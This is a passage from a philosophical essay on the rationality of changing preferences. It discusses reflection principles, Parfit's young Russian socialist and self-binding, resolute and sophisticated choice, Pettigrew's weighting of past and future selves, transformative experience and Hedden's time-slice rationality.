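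This seems right, but it changes what the argument rests on. The cost shows a fault only if the agent's later self is better placed to choose, which was already the premise of the informal argument for deferring to her. Someone who rejected that premise would think binding herself worth the price, as the man with the vasectomy does. The argument adds a practical consequence for those who accept the premise.

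The principle also limits how we can explain an agent's present choice. Suppose she would prefer the beach if she were sure that the weather would be sunny or cloudy, but prefers to stay at home because of what she might have overlooked. We can't explain this by saying that she values the beach more now but expects to value it less once she is more aware, since that combination violates the principle. We have to represent her suspicion in the catch-all instead. With sun and cloud equally likely, the beach is worth 6 if either occurs, so her preference for home makes sense only if she gives the beach a utility below 1 in the missing weather.

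### When more changes than awareness

Brian Hedden objects to a general principle of reflection for preferences because what we prefer often depends on what we have chosen. Suppose you are choosing between a flat in the city and a cottage by the sea, and you know you will grow attached to whichever you pick. If you expect to pick the flat, you expect to prefer it, so the principle requires you to prefer it already. The same holds for the cottage. What you should want would then depend on what you believe you will do, which seems the wrong way round.

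Steele and Stefánsson reply that this does not affect their principle, because if you have made a choice in the meantime, you have done more than gain awareness. The same reply applies to what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls transformative experience. They imagine an arts festival that leaves you with a fundamentally different belief system, neither better nor worse than your present one, and accept that you need not defer to your later self. Hallucinogenic drugs might change your fundamental values in the same way.

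The reply protects the principle by narrowing it, and it is not always clear which cases the principle still covers. Suppose the beachgoer foresees that discovering the missing weather, whatever it is, will put her off beaches, so that she will prefer a day at home even to a sunny beach. If this counts only as gaining awareness, she should already prefer to stay at home. If it also counts as a further change in her, the principle doesn't apply and she may keep her preference. Steele and Stefánsson's examples of transformation are much more dramatic, and they say their principle bears on when preferences among riskless outcomes should stay the same.

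But their reason for deferring to the later self is that she will see more, and a dislike of sunny beaches doesn't seem to be something she will see. If the beachgoer can say what the discovery would show her about sunny beaches, she has a reason to stay at home now. Otherwise, her forecast is more like the café-goer's forecast about her medicine, and I don't think she has to defer to it.

### Forecasts and later conduct

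Although these principles mention two times, they are all synchronic, because they concern how an agent's present attitudes fit with her present forecast of her later ones. Suppose that on Tuesday the beachgoer thinks of mist, decides that she would hate it and stays at home. If on Monday she gave even odds to later valuing the beach at −1 or 7, her preference for the beach was rational on Monday, and her preference for home is rational on Tuesday. If on Monday she was certain that she would value the beach at −1 and still valued it at 5.4, she made a mistake on Monday, and it would have been a mistake even if she had never thought of mist.

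The principles do not constrain what she prefers on Tuesday. She may make a careful forecast on Monday, have present preferences that match it perfectly, and then wake up with preferences she had given no chance. If her attitudes on Tuesday are coherent, she has not violated any form of reflection. Reflection also does not require her forecast to be reasonable. Someone who is absurdly confident that she will adore mist can satisfy reflection by valuing the beach accordingly.

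A judge therefore has to know what the agent expected on Monday to apply the principles, and her choices on the two days don't show this. If she had no view about how her preferences might change, there were no predicted preferences for her present ones to match.

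## Choose before a foreseen change of preferences

The café-goer who foresees how her medicine will change her tastes need not adopt the new tastes in advance, but she still has to decide how to act on the forecast. She may make a series of choices that each suit her at the time but together turn out badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* calls this a dynamic choice problem.

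Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives an example with more at stake. A young nineteenth-century Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. Suppose he is certain that they will, and that he has three options. He can sell his claim to the inheritance now, at a heavy discount, and give the peasants the money. He can sign a document that will give the land away automatically, which would mean legal fees and family quarrels. Or he can wait until he inherits and then choose whether to give the land away or keep it. The utilities below are invented and assume a common scale for the young man and the landowner he will become.

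| Outcome | Young man's utility | Landowner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sells his claim now and gives away the money | 6 | 1 |
| Signs the document | 9 | 1 |
| Waits, then gives the land away | 10 | 2 |
| Waits, then keeps the land | 0 | 8 |

### Four ways to act on the forecast

A naive chooser picks the plan he now likes best without asking whether he will carry it out. The young man therefore waits, intending to give the land away. Once he has inherited, he prefers keeping it by 8 to 2, so he keeps it, which is the worst outcome by his youthful standards. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) describes a more familiar case, in which a man always intends to clean his room tomorrow but each day prefers to play video games and put off the cleaning for another day.

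A sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and picks the best plan he will actually follow. The economist Robert Strotz recommended this in 1955–56 to people who cannot bind themselves, and called it consistent planning. If no lawyer will draw up the document, the young man sees that waiting leads to 0, so he sells his claim for 6. In 1976 Peter Hammond compared naive and sophisticated choice in the case of a potential addict, who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. The naive addict takes it and never stops, while the sophisticated one foresees this and abstains, although abstaining is not what she now most prefers.

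If the document is available, the young man does better to sign it, which gives him 9. Strotz also discussed this remedy, which requires foresight because the agent has to see the need for it. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models several ways for an agent to bind itself, such as deleting a later option, as a deadline does, or giving something up now to increase a later reward. The document deletes the option of keeping the land. A reward would instead have to make giving the land away more attractive to the landowner by over 6 units. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) mentions leaving money in escrow, making a public commitment and having oneself tied to the mast, like Ulysses.

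It also mentions the simpler method of deciding to be a consistent person and making the effort to become one. This is close to resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended in 1990. A resolute young man waits until he owns the land, then gives it away because he had planned to. This has a utility of 10 by his original preferences.

None of these approaches settles what the landowner should prefer. The naive young man overlooks the landowner's preferences and the sophisticated one plans around them, but both treat them as facts. The document stops the landowner from acting on them, and resolute choice requires him to act against them or find some further reason to follow the plan.

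### May the young man bind the landowner?

In Parfit's story, the young man can revoke the document only with his wife's consent, so he asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise.

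Normally the landowner could release his wife from her promise. Parfit compares the case with a smoker who makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, and with Odysseus at the mast. We may ignore what these two later ask for because addiction or temptation has clouded their judgment, but nothing has clouded the landowner's. If the wife thinks he cannot release her, she must think she made her promise to someone else, the young man of whom her husband is only a "later self".

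Parfit defends this way of thinking with the view that a person's survival consists in bodily and psychological continuity. The psychological links, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits, vary in strength over time. Where they are weak, he thinks it more plausible that an earlier promise is less binding, and that the person who received it is no longer there to waive it.

Beck (1989) objects in *Parfit and the Russians* that this proves too much. If a promise cannot bind one's later selves, the young man has no right to sign away land that only a later self will own. The wife will also have changed in twenty years or so, and if she is a new self, her promise no longer binds her. Beck adds that a marriage vow lapses when one spouse dies. If the young man's loss of his ideals amounts to his death, his wife is a widow, and nobody is left with the power to revoke the document.

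Parfit claims only that his view of identity makes such conclusions more plausible, not that it entails them, so he need not accept all of this. But Beck's first point is hard to avoid. The more the landowner is like a different person from the young man, the stronger the wife's reason for ignoring his release, and the weaker the young man's claim to dispose of the landowner's property. This is an objection to the young man's right to sign, but it does not show that signing is a bad choice by his own preferences.

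Whether the choice is wise also depends on why his ideals will fade. Steele and Stefánsson approved of the man who had a vasectomy while he still remembered his toddlers' sleepless nights, but not of the beachgoer who would pay to act before she knew more. If the Russian expects comfort to dull his memory of how the peasants live, he is like the first man. If he expects to learn from running an estate that small farms there soon fail, he is like the beachgoer and should leave himself room to respond. If he will simply come to care less about other people, neither comparison applies, because his older self will be neither better nor worse informed, and it is hard to see what could show that binding him is a mistake.

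### Is it rational to carry out the old plan?

In the example, both the young man and the landowner do better with resolute choice than with signing or selling. The landowner would get 2 by giving the land away as planned, but only 1 if his younger self had not trusted him. McClennen had this sort of gain in mind when he described "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves", a passage quoted in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013). The arrangement need not give the earlier self everything he wants. If the landowner kept the manor house, the outcome might be worth 9.5 to the young man and 4 to the landowner, and both would still prefer it to signing.

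But the landowner prefers to keep the land once he has it. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how a resolute agent could stick to a plan, and rejects them all as replies to money-pump arguments. The accounts apply to the landowner as follows.

| Version | Why he gives the land away | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | He follows the plan although he prefers, all things considered, to keep the land | It is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice |
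| Revision | Adopting the plan changed his later preferences | If he must change his preferences to avoid a loss, they were at fault |
| Constraint | Having adopted the plan, he cannot deviate from it | People are still able to abandon their plans |
| Second-order | A preference for steadfastness outweighs his desire for the land | His overall preferences should already include it |
| Fine-grained | He prefers giving the land as planned to keeping it in breach of the plan | Having once made a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it |
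| Conservative | He follows the plan unless he prefers not to | Where he lacks a preference for the plan, deviating does not seem irrational |

The conservative version does not help here, because the landowner prefers to deviate. The constraint version does not help either, because it amounts to giving the young man a binding document with no drawbacks. Gustafsson points out that a plan that could remove later options would be an extra option, which belongs in the decision tree and may have drawbacks.

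McClennen's supporters could defend the first version by comparing the landowner's 2 with the 1 he would have had without the plan. Gustafsson replies that this comparison mattered when the young man was adopting the plan. By the time the landowner chooses, the alternative to 2 is 8. Defenders of resolute choice will not accept this reply, because they deny that only the options still open matter. But they then have to explain why a man should give up something he wants in order to complete a bargain that has already benefited him.

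Two of Gustafsson's other objections are weaker when preferences change than in the money pumps he designed them for. His objection to revision suits cyclic preferences, but the young man's ideals and the landowner's love of property are each coherent. If making a plan were enough to preserve the ideals, that would show that the young man could prevent the change, not that either set of preferences was at fault. This is the only version of the case in which his later preferences would match his earlier ones, and the match would be an effect of planning, not a requirement of rationality.

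Against the fine-grained version, Gustafsson says that if we leave out the bare fact of the plan, the agent preferred the deviation even when she made the plan. This is true of an agent with constant preferences. But the young man always preferred giving the land away to keeping it, so his plan expressed something he wanted. He also passed up the document, which was worth 9 to him, because he trusted his older self to carry out the plan.

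This seems the best reply for resolute choice. The landowner's reason for giving the land away is that someone relied on him, and we don't usually dismiss another person's reliance as a sunk cost. But he will act on this reason only if he cares about being loyal to his younger self. If he does, giving the land away may be what he prefers all things considered, and we should change the utilities in the table. If he doesn't, we may call him disloyal, but we haven't shown that he is irrational.

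### Combine the utilities of past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes that an agent should treat her selves at different times as a group and decide by a weighted average of their utilities. Suppose that as a boy the Russian most wanted to run the estates as his father did. Now a young man deciding what to do, he predicts that he will keep the land if he waits.

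| | Boy | Young man | Landowner | Average with weights 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | Average with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the claim | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Sign the document | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 3.4 |
| Wait, and keep the land | 9 | 0 | 8 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

He should sign under the first set of weights and wait under the second. Pettigrew thinks rationality places few strict requirements on the weights, and looks instead for reasonable ones. Following Parfit, he gives more weight to selves that are more closely connected with the present one through shared memories, beliefs and values. This favours the first set, since the landowner will have abandoned what the young man cares about most. An agent may also owe something to a past self whose sacrifices benefit her now. If the young man lived frugally to keep the estates out of debt, the landowner would have a reason to give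 some weight to the young man's wishes.

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks that an agent should maximize expected utility by her present credences and utilities, even if this prevents her later self from getting what she wants. On his view the young man should sign. One could add that a person who cares about her later self's wishes already has that concern among her present preferences, so averaging would count it twice. But some people do not care about their later selves' wishes, or resent them, and Pettigrew's method would still give those wishes weight. If, as Pettigrew allows, rationality constrains the weights very little, it is hard to settle by appeal to rationality whether those wishes should count.

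Averaging has the same problem of scale as Desire Reflection. Multiplying all the landowner's utilities by 3 does not change his preferences, but with the first set of weights it makes the average 6.4 for signing and 8.1 for waiting, which reverses the young man's decision. Isaacs raised the same difficulty about averaging the utilities of different people.

Past selves raise a further problem because people remember poorly how much they valued things. The young man could average over several guesses about what he wanted as a boy. Averaging works for the future, where several selves really are possible, but it is stranger for the past. The reason for respecting a past self was that he actually made sacrifices, which a merely possible boy did not.

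Averaging also doesn't remove the conflict between the young man and the landowner. If we leave out the boy, and each man gives the other a weight of 0.3, the young man values giving the land away at 7.6 and keeping it at 2.4. The landowner values giving it away at 4.4 and keeping it at 5.6. They disagree even though both follow Pettigrew's method, because each gives himself the most weight. The young man must still predict what the landowner will do and decide whether to bind him. The landowner would give the land away only if he gave his younger self a weight above 0.375.

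Pettigrew's proposal thus regulates decisions without requiring a person's different selves to have the same utilities. The landowner need not care about the peasants, but he must give some weight to his younger self's concern for them when he decides.

### When the agent cannot tell what she will want

The Russian knows how he will change, whereas Laurie Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) considers agents who do not know how their choices will change them. Her main example is having a first child. Such an experience is epistemically transformative, because you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative, because it changes your core preferences.

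Paul challenges the use of decision theory in deliberation. To compare having a child with remaining childless, you need a utility for each. Paul thinks you would normally assign these utilities by imagining yourself living each life, but you cannot imagine being a parent well enough to do this. Statistics about other parents are too coarse to predict how you will find parenthood. You may know how the choice would affect your finances and your partner, but the unknown experience might be good or bad enough to outweigh those effects. Even if you could forecast your new preferences, you would still have to decide whether they or your present ones should guide you.

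Paul's own solution is to ask whether you want to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. The "revelatory value" of this discovery does not depend on forecasting the experience. But Paul also holds that an authentic choice rests on imaginative acquaintance with the outcomes, which a choice based on revelatory value lacks.

Pettigrew replies that you can treat the unknown utility as another uncertainty. Suppose 30% of parents who were once like you value life as a parent at 1 and 70% value it at 5. If you have no better evidence about yourself, its expected value is 3.8, and you should have a child if a childless life is worth less than that to you. This requires their utilities to be on the same scale as yours, and you may doubt that other people's experience tells you enough about your own.

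Reuter and Messerli (2018) suggest that you may not need to know the value of the experience to choose. In one illustration, a partner's wishes carry 40% of the weight and favour having a child, money carries 35% and favours neither side, and the experience carries 25%. Even if the experience counts wholly against parenthood, having a child scores 0.575 and remaining childless scores 0.425. Reuter and Messerli also asked people how much weight they gave the experience, and it was usually too little for its unknown value to change the choice. Paul and two colleagues replied that people may give less weight to a consideration just because they cannot evaluate it.

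Steele and Stefánsson reply, in a 2022 article, that transformative choices are best understood as choices in which the agent expects her awareness to grow. A prospective parent is unsure which outcome will occur, and she has not even thought of some of the possibilities. She can still choose by giving a catch-all a credence and a utility, as the beachgoer did for the missing weather. Steele and Stefánsson think planning is the greater difficulty. A sophisticated chooser has to predict what she will do at each later step, and a prospective parent who plans to return to work after a year may be unable to say what she will then want, or even which considerations will influence her.

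This seems a better diagnosis than Paul's because it explains why the choice is hard without implying that any choice would do. But a utility for the catch-all may be little more than a guess, and the reply doesn't settle whose preferences should count if they conflict. It also doesn't require the parent to keep valuing what she valued before.

### Commitments made before awareness grew

An agent may also bind herself and then think of a possibility that would have changed her mind. Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss this problem for artificial agents in *Open-minded updatelessness*. They worry that early systems with general intelligence might rush into commitments to gain an advantage over rivals before thinking of everything relevant. An updateless agent acts on the policy that was best from her starting point instead of choosing afresh each time she learns something. This makes her commitments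 credible, but her starting point may have left out a relevant possibility.

Their example is a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Alice's opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. If her policy is to dare even after seeing him dare, he swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve when he dares, he dares and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. Alice therefore adopts a policy of always daring. Then she sees her opponent dare, which she had thought impossible, and it occurs to her that he may be a "crazy" type who dares whatever her policy is.

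- A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to her policy. She is dynamically consistent, but she will crash if her opponent is crazy.
- An open-minded agent asks what credences she should have had at the start if she had thought of crazy opponents, and follows the policy that would then have been best. If she gives the crazy type a probability p, always daring is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so she swerves if p is above 1/10.

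Open-mindedness can leave an agent exploitable. A normal opponent who predicts that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy types can dare in order to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues also define an agent who is open-minded except where this would let others exploit her, and who keeps daring in this case. They show that no policy can always be both unexploitable and optimal by the agent's revised starting point. They prefer optimality because they think the agent who avoids exploitation gives up too much to do so.

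Suppose the Russian signs his document, and later, when he is a landowner, it occurs to him that moneylenders will soon take the peasants' plots. If he is open-minded, he asks what his younger self should have signed had he thought of this, and perhaps gives the land to the village in common. If he has merely lost interest in the peasants, the method as it applies to Alice does not release him from his commitment, because it revises her credences but not her utilities. Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about their values too. If the landowner could also treat his younger self as having started with his new values, he would conclude that the young man should never have signed, and no commitment would survive a change of preference.

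A landowner who wants to keep his estates has to be careful even if he may revise only his credences. Like Alice's opponent, he would gain if the right possibilities came to mind, so he will find it easy to think of reasons why the peasants would be better off without the land.

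## Weigh reasons for stability that do not depend on loss

Most of the arguments so far do not apply to an agent who neither plans nor predicts changes in her preferences. Some philosophers think she still has reason to stay close to her earlier preferences, even if nobody could ever exploit her.

### Effort, past reasoning and the uses of stable preferences

The formal methods for revising a ranking assume conservatism, and Grüne-Yanoff offers three reasons for it. One is that revision takes effort. A diner who comes to prefer the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one has to work out what else must change, and the work grows quickly with the number of changes. Living by the new ranking may be harder. An addict may decide that consistency requires her to give up a craving, but the craving may still influence her for years.

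Other reasons can easily outweigh effort, and keeping the old preferences does not always take less effort. If the diner wakes up one day with her whole ranking reversed, the change took her no effort but going back would, so by this argument she should keep the new ranking. Keeping old preferences can also be harder after a change of ontology. De Blanc's method for translating old utilities would take too much computation for large models, while dropping a preference that no longer makes sense may be easy.

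Preferences also store the results of past reasoning. The diner may once have compared the restaurants carefully and forgotten everything except which one she preferred. If she drops that preference, she loses what Grüne-Yanoff calls accumulated capital. This reason for stability has a better claim to be a matter of rationality, since ignoring evidence is a familiar reasoning error. But the preference is only evidence, like the advice of a friend who has forgotten his sources, and better information can override it. The argument also fails to support preferences that did not come from reasoning, such as the taste for the smell of old books, so it protects derived preferences better than fundamental ones.

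Past reasoning is hard to use after a change of ontology. If the person who wanted two lamps to light at the same moment remembers her purpose, she doesn't need her old preference to remind her of it. If she has forgotten it, her old preference still reminds her that she had a reason, but she cannot tell which successor preference that reason would have supported.

Finally, people would find it very difficult to make long-range plans and check them against their current preferences if those preferences kept changing for no reason. Grüne-Yanoff adds that preferences are part of a person's identity, so anyone who values that identity should not change them needlessly.

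These reasons for stability count against constant change, but they have little force against a single change that upsets no plans. Someone who wants to become a different person, as some converts do, may even welcome the disruption. A change of ontology usually leaves everyday plans intact, as when an astronomer accepts relativity, but it may disrupt a person's identity. Someone who organized her life around obeying God and then loses her faith cannot preserve that part of her identity by changing her preferences as little as possible.

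### Bratman on plans and self-governance

The philosopher Michael Bratman has built a theory of agency around the need for stable plans. He thinks that an intention is part of a plan, not just a strong desire. The plan is usually partial, and the agent fills it in as the time approaches. Someone who decides in January to go to Rome in June can stop comparing Rome with Lisbon, ask for time off and arrange to meet a friend there. She could do none of this if she reopened the question every time Lisbon came to mind. A rational planner therefore tends not to reconsider without a reason.

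This argument supports a useful habit, but it doesn't explain why she should stick to a plan on an occasion when dropping it would do no harm. In later work, Bratman appeals to self-governance, by which he means directing one's life by what one cares about. To govern her life over time, an agent needs her plans at different times to support one another, much as the intentions of people who act together do.

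Jean-Paul Sartre describes a student in wartime France who has to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his sick mother, and who has no idea how to weigh one against the other. In the version Doody (2019) discusses in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, he joins the army, finishes basic training and then goes home. Suppose he has learned nothing new and cares about the same things as before. Each decision is defensible by itself, but he has drifted between the two options without following a course of his own. If he wants to govern his life over time, he has a reason to carry on with whatever he chose first. Bratman thinks planners like us have good reason to want this.

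The argument protects plans better than preferences, because it applies when the agent still cares about what the plan was for. The Russian landowner has lost the ideals that led him to plan to give away his land, so he would not be directing his life by what he cares about if he gave it away, unless he also cared about loyalty to his younger self. The argument also depends on the agent's wanting to govern herself over time. Someone content to take each day as it came would miss something valuable, but it is hard to find a contradiction in her attitudes.

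A plan can survive a change of ontology and turn out to be less complete than it seemed. The person with the lamps may have planned to light them at the same moment. Once she accepts relativity, she has to specify by whose clocks. Bratman's account gives her a reason to settle this and then keep to her answer, but it does not determine which clocks she should choose.

### Continuity as a condition of being one agent

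A bolder claim is that some continuity of attitudes is part of what makes someone a single agent. Agents carry out projects, and nobody can carry out a project if the attitudes they start with have no connection to the attitudes they finish with. The philosopher David Velleman makes the related claim that action by its nature aims at making sense to oneself and others, and that without this aim we would not be agents at all. Doody objects that mosquitoes are arguably agents, though they have no such aim. Even if Velleman is right, a preference can change suddenly and still make sense, as when someone loses her taste for company after a death.

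A condition of agency is also difficult to turn into a rule that agents can break. If a change is so great that the earlier and later attitudes do not belong to one agent, there is nobody to call irrational. If the change is smaller, the agent has met the condition. A defender could plausibly say that agency comes in degrees and that we should try to be more unified. But unity is then one good among others, and an agent may have reason to sacrifice some of it.

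### Hedden's time-slice rationality

Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, rejects all fundamental requirements that link a person's attitudes at different times. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Hedden holds that the attitudes someone ought to have at a time do not depend directly on her attitudes at other times, and that she should treat her beliefs about her own past and future attitudes the same way she treats her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

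Hedden introduces a physicist called Fickle Frank, who changes his mind about quantum mechanics several times a day without any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, while physicists who defend the same range of theories at a conference do not. Hedden argues that a body of evidence supports only one set of beliefs, so for most of the day Frank must hold beliefs that his evidence does not support. The physicists probably have different evidence, so they may all be right to believe what they do. This explains the difference without the assumption we might otherwise make, that Frank owes his earlier self a consistency that the physicists do not owe one another.

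One of Hedden's arguments against a rule requiring people to respect their own earlier credences concerns personal identity. Suppose a machine destroys a woman in New York and creates an exact copy of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original woman. According to Hedden, we can use each copy's evidence to work out what she should believe without settling that dispute. The rule, however, would require us to settle it first. We could replace identity in the rule with psychological continuity, but Hedden doubts that we could say how much continuity matters or why it should bear on what is true.

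His other argument is that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present mental states. Past attitudes then matter only through the traces they have left. He borrows a case in which a coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, the guardians will replace your memory of the journey with a false memory of mountains when you arrive. You go by the mountains and are certain of it on the way, but once you arrive you should be only 50% confident that you came that way, because you would have the same memory either way. Conditionalization would not lower your credence, since you have learned nothing new.

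Grüne-Yanoff's three reasons can withstand both arguments. Whoever each copy of the woman is, it would take her effort to revise the preferences she woke up with, and those preferences are evidence of reasoning that somebody did. The three reasons support a presumption in favour of one's current preferences, which Hedden could accept.

### One correct set of preferences

Hedden's paper is about belief, but his book *Reasons without Persons* extends the view to preferences. Lenman (2017) reports in *Reasons without Humans* that the book rejects the rule that an agent's ultimate preferences, meaning her preferences among completely specified possible worlds, should never change. Hedden proposes instead that only one set of ultimate preferences is rational given a body of evidence, and he favours a stronger version in which the same set is rational whatever the evidence.

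On the stronger version, only one set of ultimate preferences is ever rational, so anyone whose ultimate preferences change must have had the wrong ones before or have the wrong ones now. Hedden therefore finds a fault wherever the rule he rejects would, but he attributes it to the agent's preferences at a single time. Ordinary changes of taste need not involve a fault, because a completely specified world includes facts about what people enjoy in it. Someone who stops liking bananas may still rank worlds as she did before.

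Hedden argues that the fundamental facts about what is better can be known without evidence, and that an ideally rational agent is certain of all such facts. Lenman thinks this argument is far too quick, and doubts that there are interesting facts about value that do not depend on human nature and society. He also objects that nobody has preferences among complete worlds, which are too large and complex to think about one by one.

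Much of Hedden's case depends on this point. Evidence may settle what Frank should believe, but if nothing similar settles what we should ultimately prefer, a person could swap one permissible set of preferences for another every morning and be blameless each time. Hedden mentions a fallback for beliefs, a rule against being disposed, at any one time, to abandon one's present credences. A similar rule could apply to preferences, but it would count against someone who is generally fickle and not against someone who has a single unexplained change of heart.

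### Replies to the time-slice view

Lenman imagines a Professor Lucky, who forms all her beliefs and makes all her decisions at random. By luck, they are always the ones that Hedden's principles recommend at each moment. Yet it seems absurd to call her rational. This shows that it matters how we arrive at our attitudes. It does not yet show that rationality links different times, because Hedden could reply that at any given moment Lucky lacks a disposition to respond to her evidence.

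Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that diachronic norms could govern processes such as reasoning, and that Hedden's arguments do not count against such norms. The idea also applies to preferences. Someone who begins to weigh two careers, loses patience halfway and simply adopts a preference may have coherent attitudes at every moment and still have deliberated badly. Hedden can accept norms for reasoning as long as they derive from norms for single times, so that good reasoning is whatever tends to produce the right attitudes. This view is harder to accept if there is no single right set of preferences for reasoning to produce.

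Another objection draws on Bratman's idea of partial plans. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one diachronic norm for reasoning, which is to fill in the details of such plans. Suppose someone intends to go to Rome in June but never gets round to choosing a flight. On any day she could reasonably have put it off until the next, so it is hard to find a moment when she went wrong. Hedden compares having stable intentions to having a good memory, which is useful but not rationally required. The comparison fits someone who forgets about Rome better than someone who remembers her plan every day and does nothing about it.

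### Why diachronic norms might only seem to exist

If Hedden is right, we need to explain why some changes of mind look irrational. Doody compares two game shows. In the first, a contestant can add a $50 voucher to either a beach holiday or a skiing holiday before choosing one to take. She slightly prefers the beach, so she adds the voucher to that. A moment later she starts to think about the slopes and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. Her first choice was reasonable as long as she thought there was at least an even chance that she would still prefer the beach, but her behaviour over the whole game looks foolish.

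In the second show, the prizes are a ranch holiday, which she slightly prefers, and a cruise. She doesn't know which box holds which, but everyone knows there is a 5/6 chance that the ranch is in box B. She puts the voucher in box B, learns that the ranch is in box A, and takes box A. She has again missed $50 she could have had, but we think she was just unlucky.

Doody's explanation is that in the first show the contestant could have hidden her change of mind by taking the beach holiday, while in the second everyone would have known that she had lost her bet whichever box she took. People depend on cooperation, so they want to seem predictable and sensible to others, and they have come to want a flattering and plausible story about themselves for its own sake. Doody compares this to liking sweet things, which presumably evolved because sugar is nourishing, though people also enjoy calorie-free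 sweeteners. The contestant who takes the skiing holiday therefore frustrates a desire she has at that moment, which is a synchronic fault.

The explanation also accounts for why we sympathize with Sartre's student. The stakes are much higher for him than for the contestant, so his story about himself should matter less. Months pass between his decisions, and the choice may change who he is, which would give him a new story to tell. A change of ontology deserves little blame for a similar reason, since "I learned that simultaneity is relative" is a respectable story.

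Doody admits that the evolutionary part of the account is speculative, though he cites psychological evidence that people care about how they present themselves, even in private. A harder problem is that an alien with no interest in its reputation would also seem foolish to leave the voucher behind. Doody replies that we learned to judge rationality among social creatures, and that calling people irrational is partly a way of pressing them to be predictable. This may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

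A better test would be to show the contestant's preferences to the audience on a screen throughout the first game. She could then hide nothing, so if Doody is right, taking the skiing holiday should no longer seem foolish. If it still did, concealment could not be the whole explanation.

Like Thoma's case against cyclic preferences, Doody's explanation depends on a desire that an agent may lack. And an agent who only wants a good story about herself could satisfy that desire by acting as though her preferences had not changed. The desire gives her a reason to take the beach holiday, but not to keep preferring it.

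### Two diners with the same final ranking

Clara ranks the Afghan restaurant (A) first, the Bangladeshi (B) second and the Chinese (C) third. Ines ranks them B, A, C. Both sample the menus and come to prefer C to A, and both end up ranking them C, A, B. Clara has reversed two comparisons, the fewest that would put C above A. Ines could have reversed only one, giving B, C, A, but she has reversed all three. She has no reason for the other two changes, and she neither planned nor foresaw them.

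| Position | What is wrong with Ines's change |
|---|---|
| Effort | She did unnecessary work, unless the new ranking simply came to her |
| Past reasoning | She discarded whatever had led her to put B first |
| Planning and identity | Very little, unless other plans depended on B |
| Bratman's self-governance | Nothing, unless she also drops a plan that she still has good reason to carry out |
| Continuity of agency | Nothing, because she is clearly still one agent |
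| Norms on processes | Something, if she reached the ranking by careless reasoning |
| Hedden's time-slice view | Nothing that is not equally wrong with Clara |
| Doody's explanation | Nothing in the ranking, though she may look fickle if her friends notice |

Suppose Ines had booked a table at B for a friend's birthday because the friend loves the food there. If she now cancels and takes everyone to C, Bratman can criticize her, because her reason for choosing B has not changed. But her mistake is dropping the plan, since she could have kept the booking and still preferred C.

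Grüne-Yanoff would not object if Ines, like the diner with a new taste for light meals, had a reason for each reversal. His strongest objection to her actual change is that she threw away the results of earlier reasoning, but this objection fails if she had ranked B first on a whim.

The comparison between the two diners also relies on a fixed list of restaurants. Suppose instead that two people wanted the lamps to light at the same moment, and both come to accept relativity. One now wants the lamps to light together by clocks on Earth, and the other no longer cares when they light. If both had wanted absolute simultaneity, each has lost that preference and the first has also acquired a new one, even though the second seems to have changed more.
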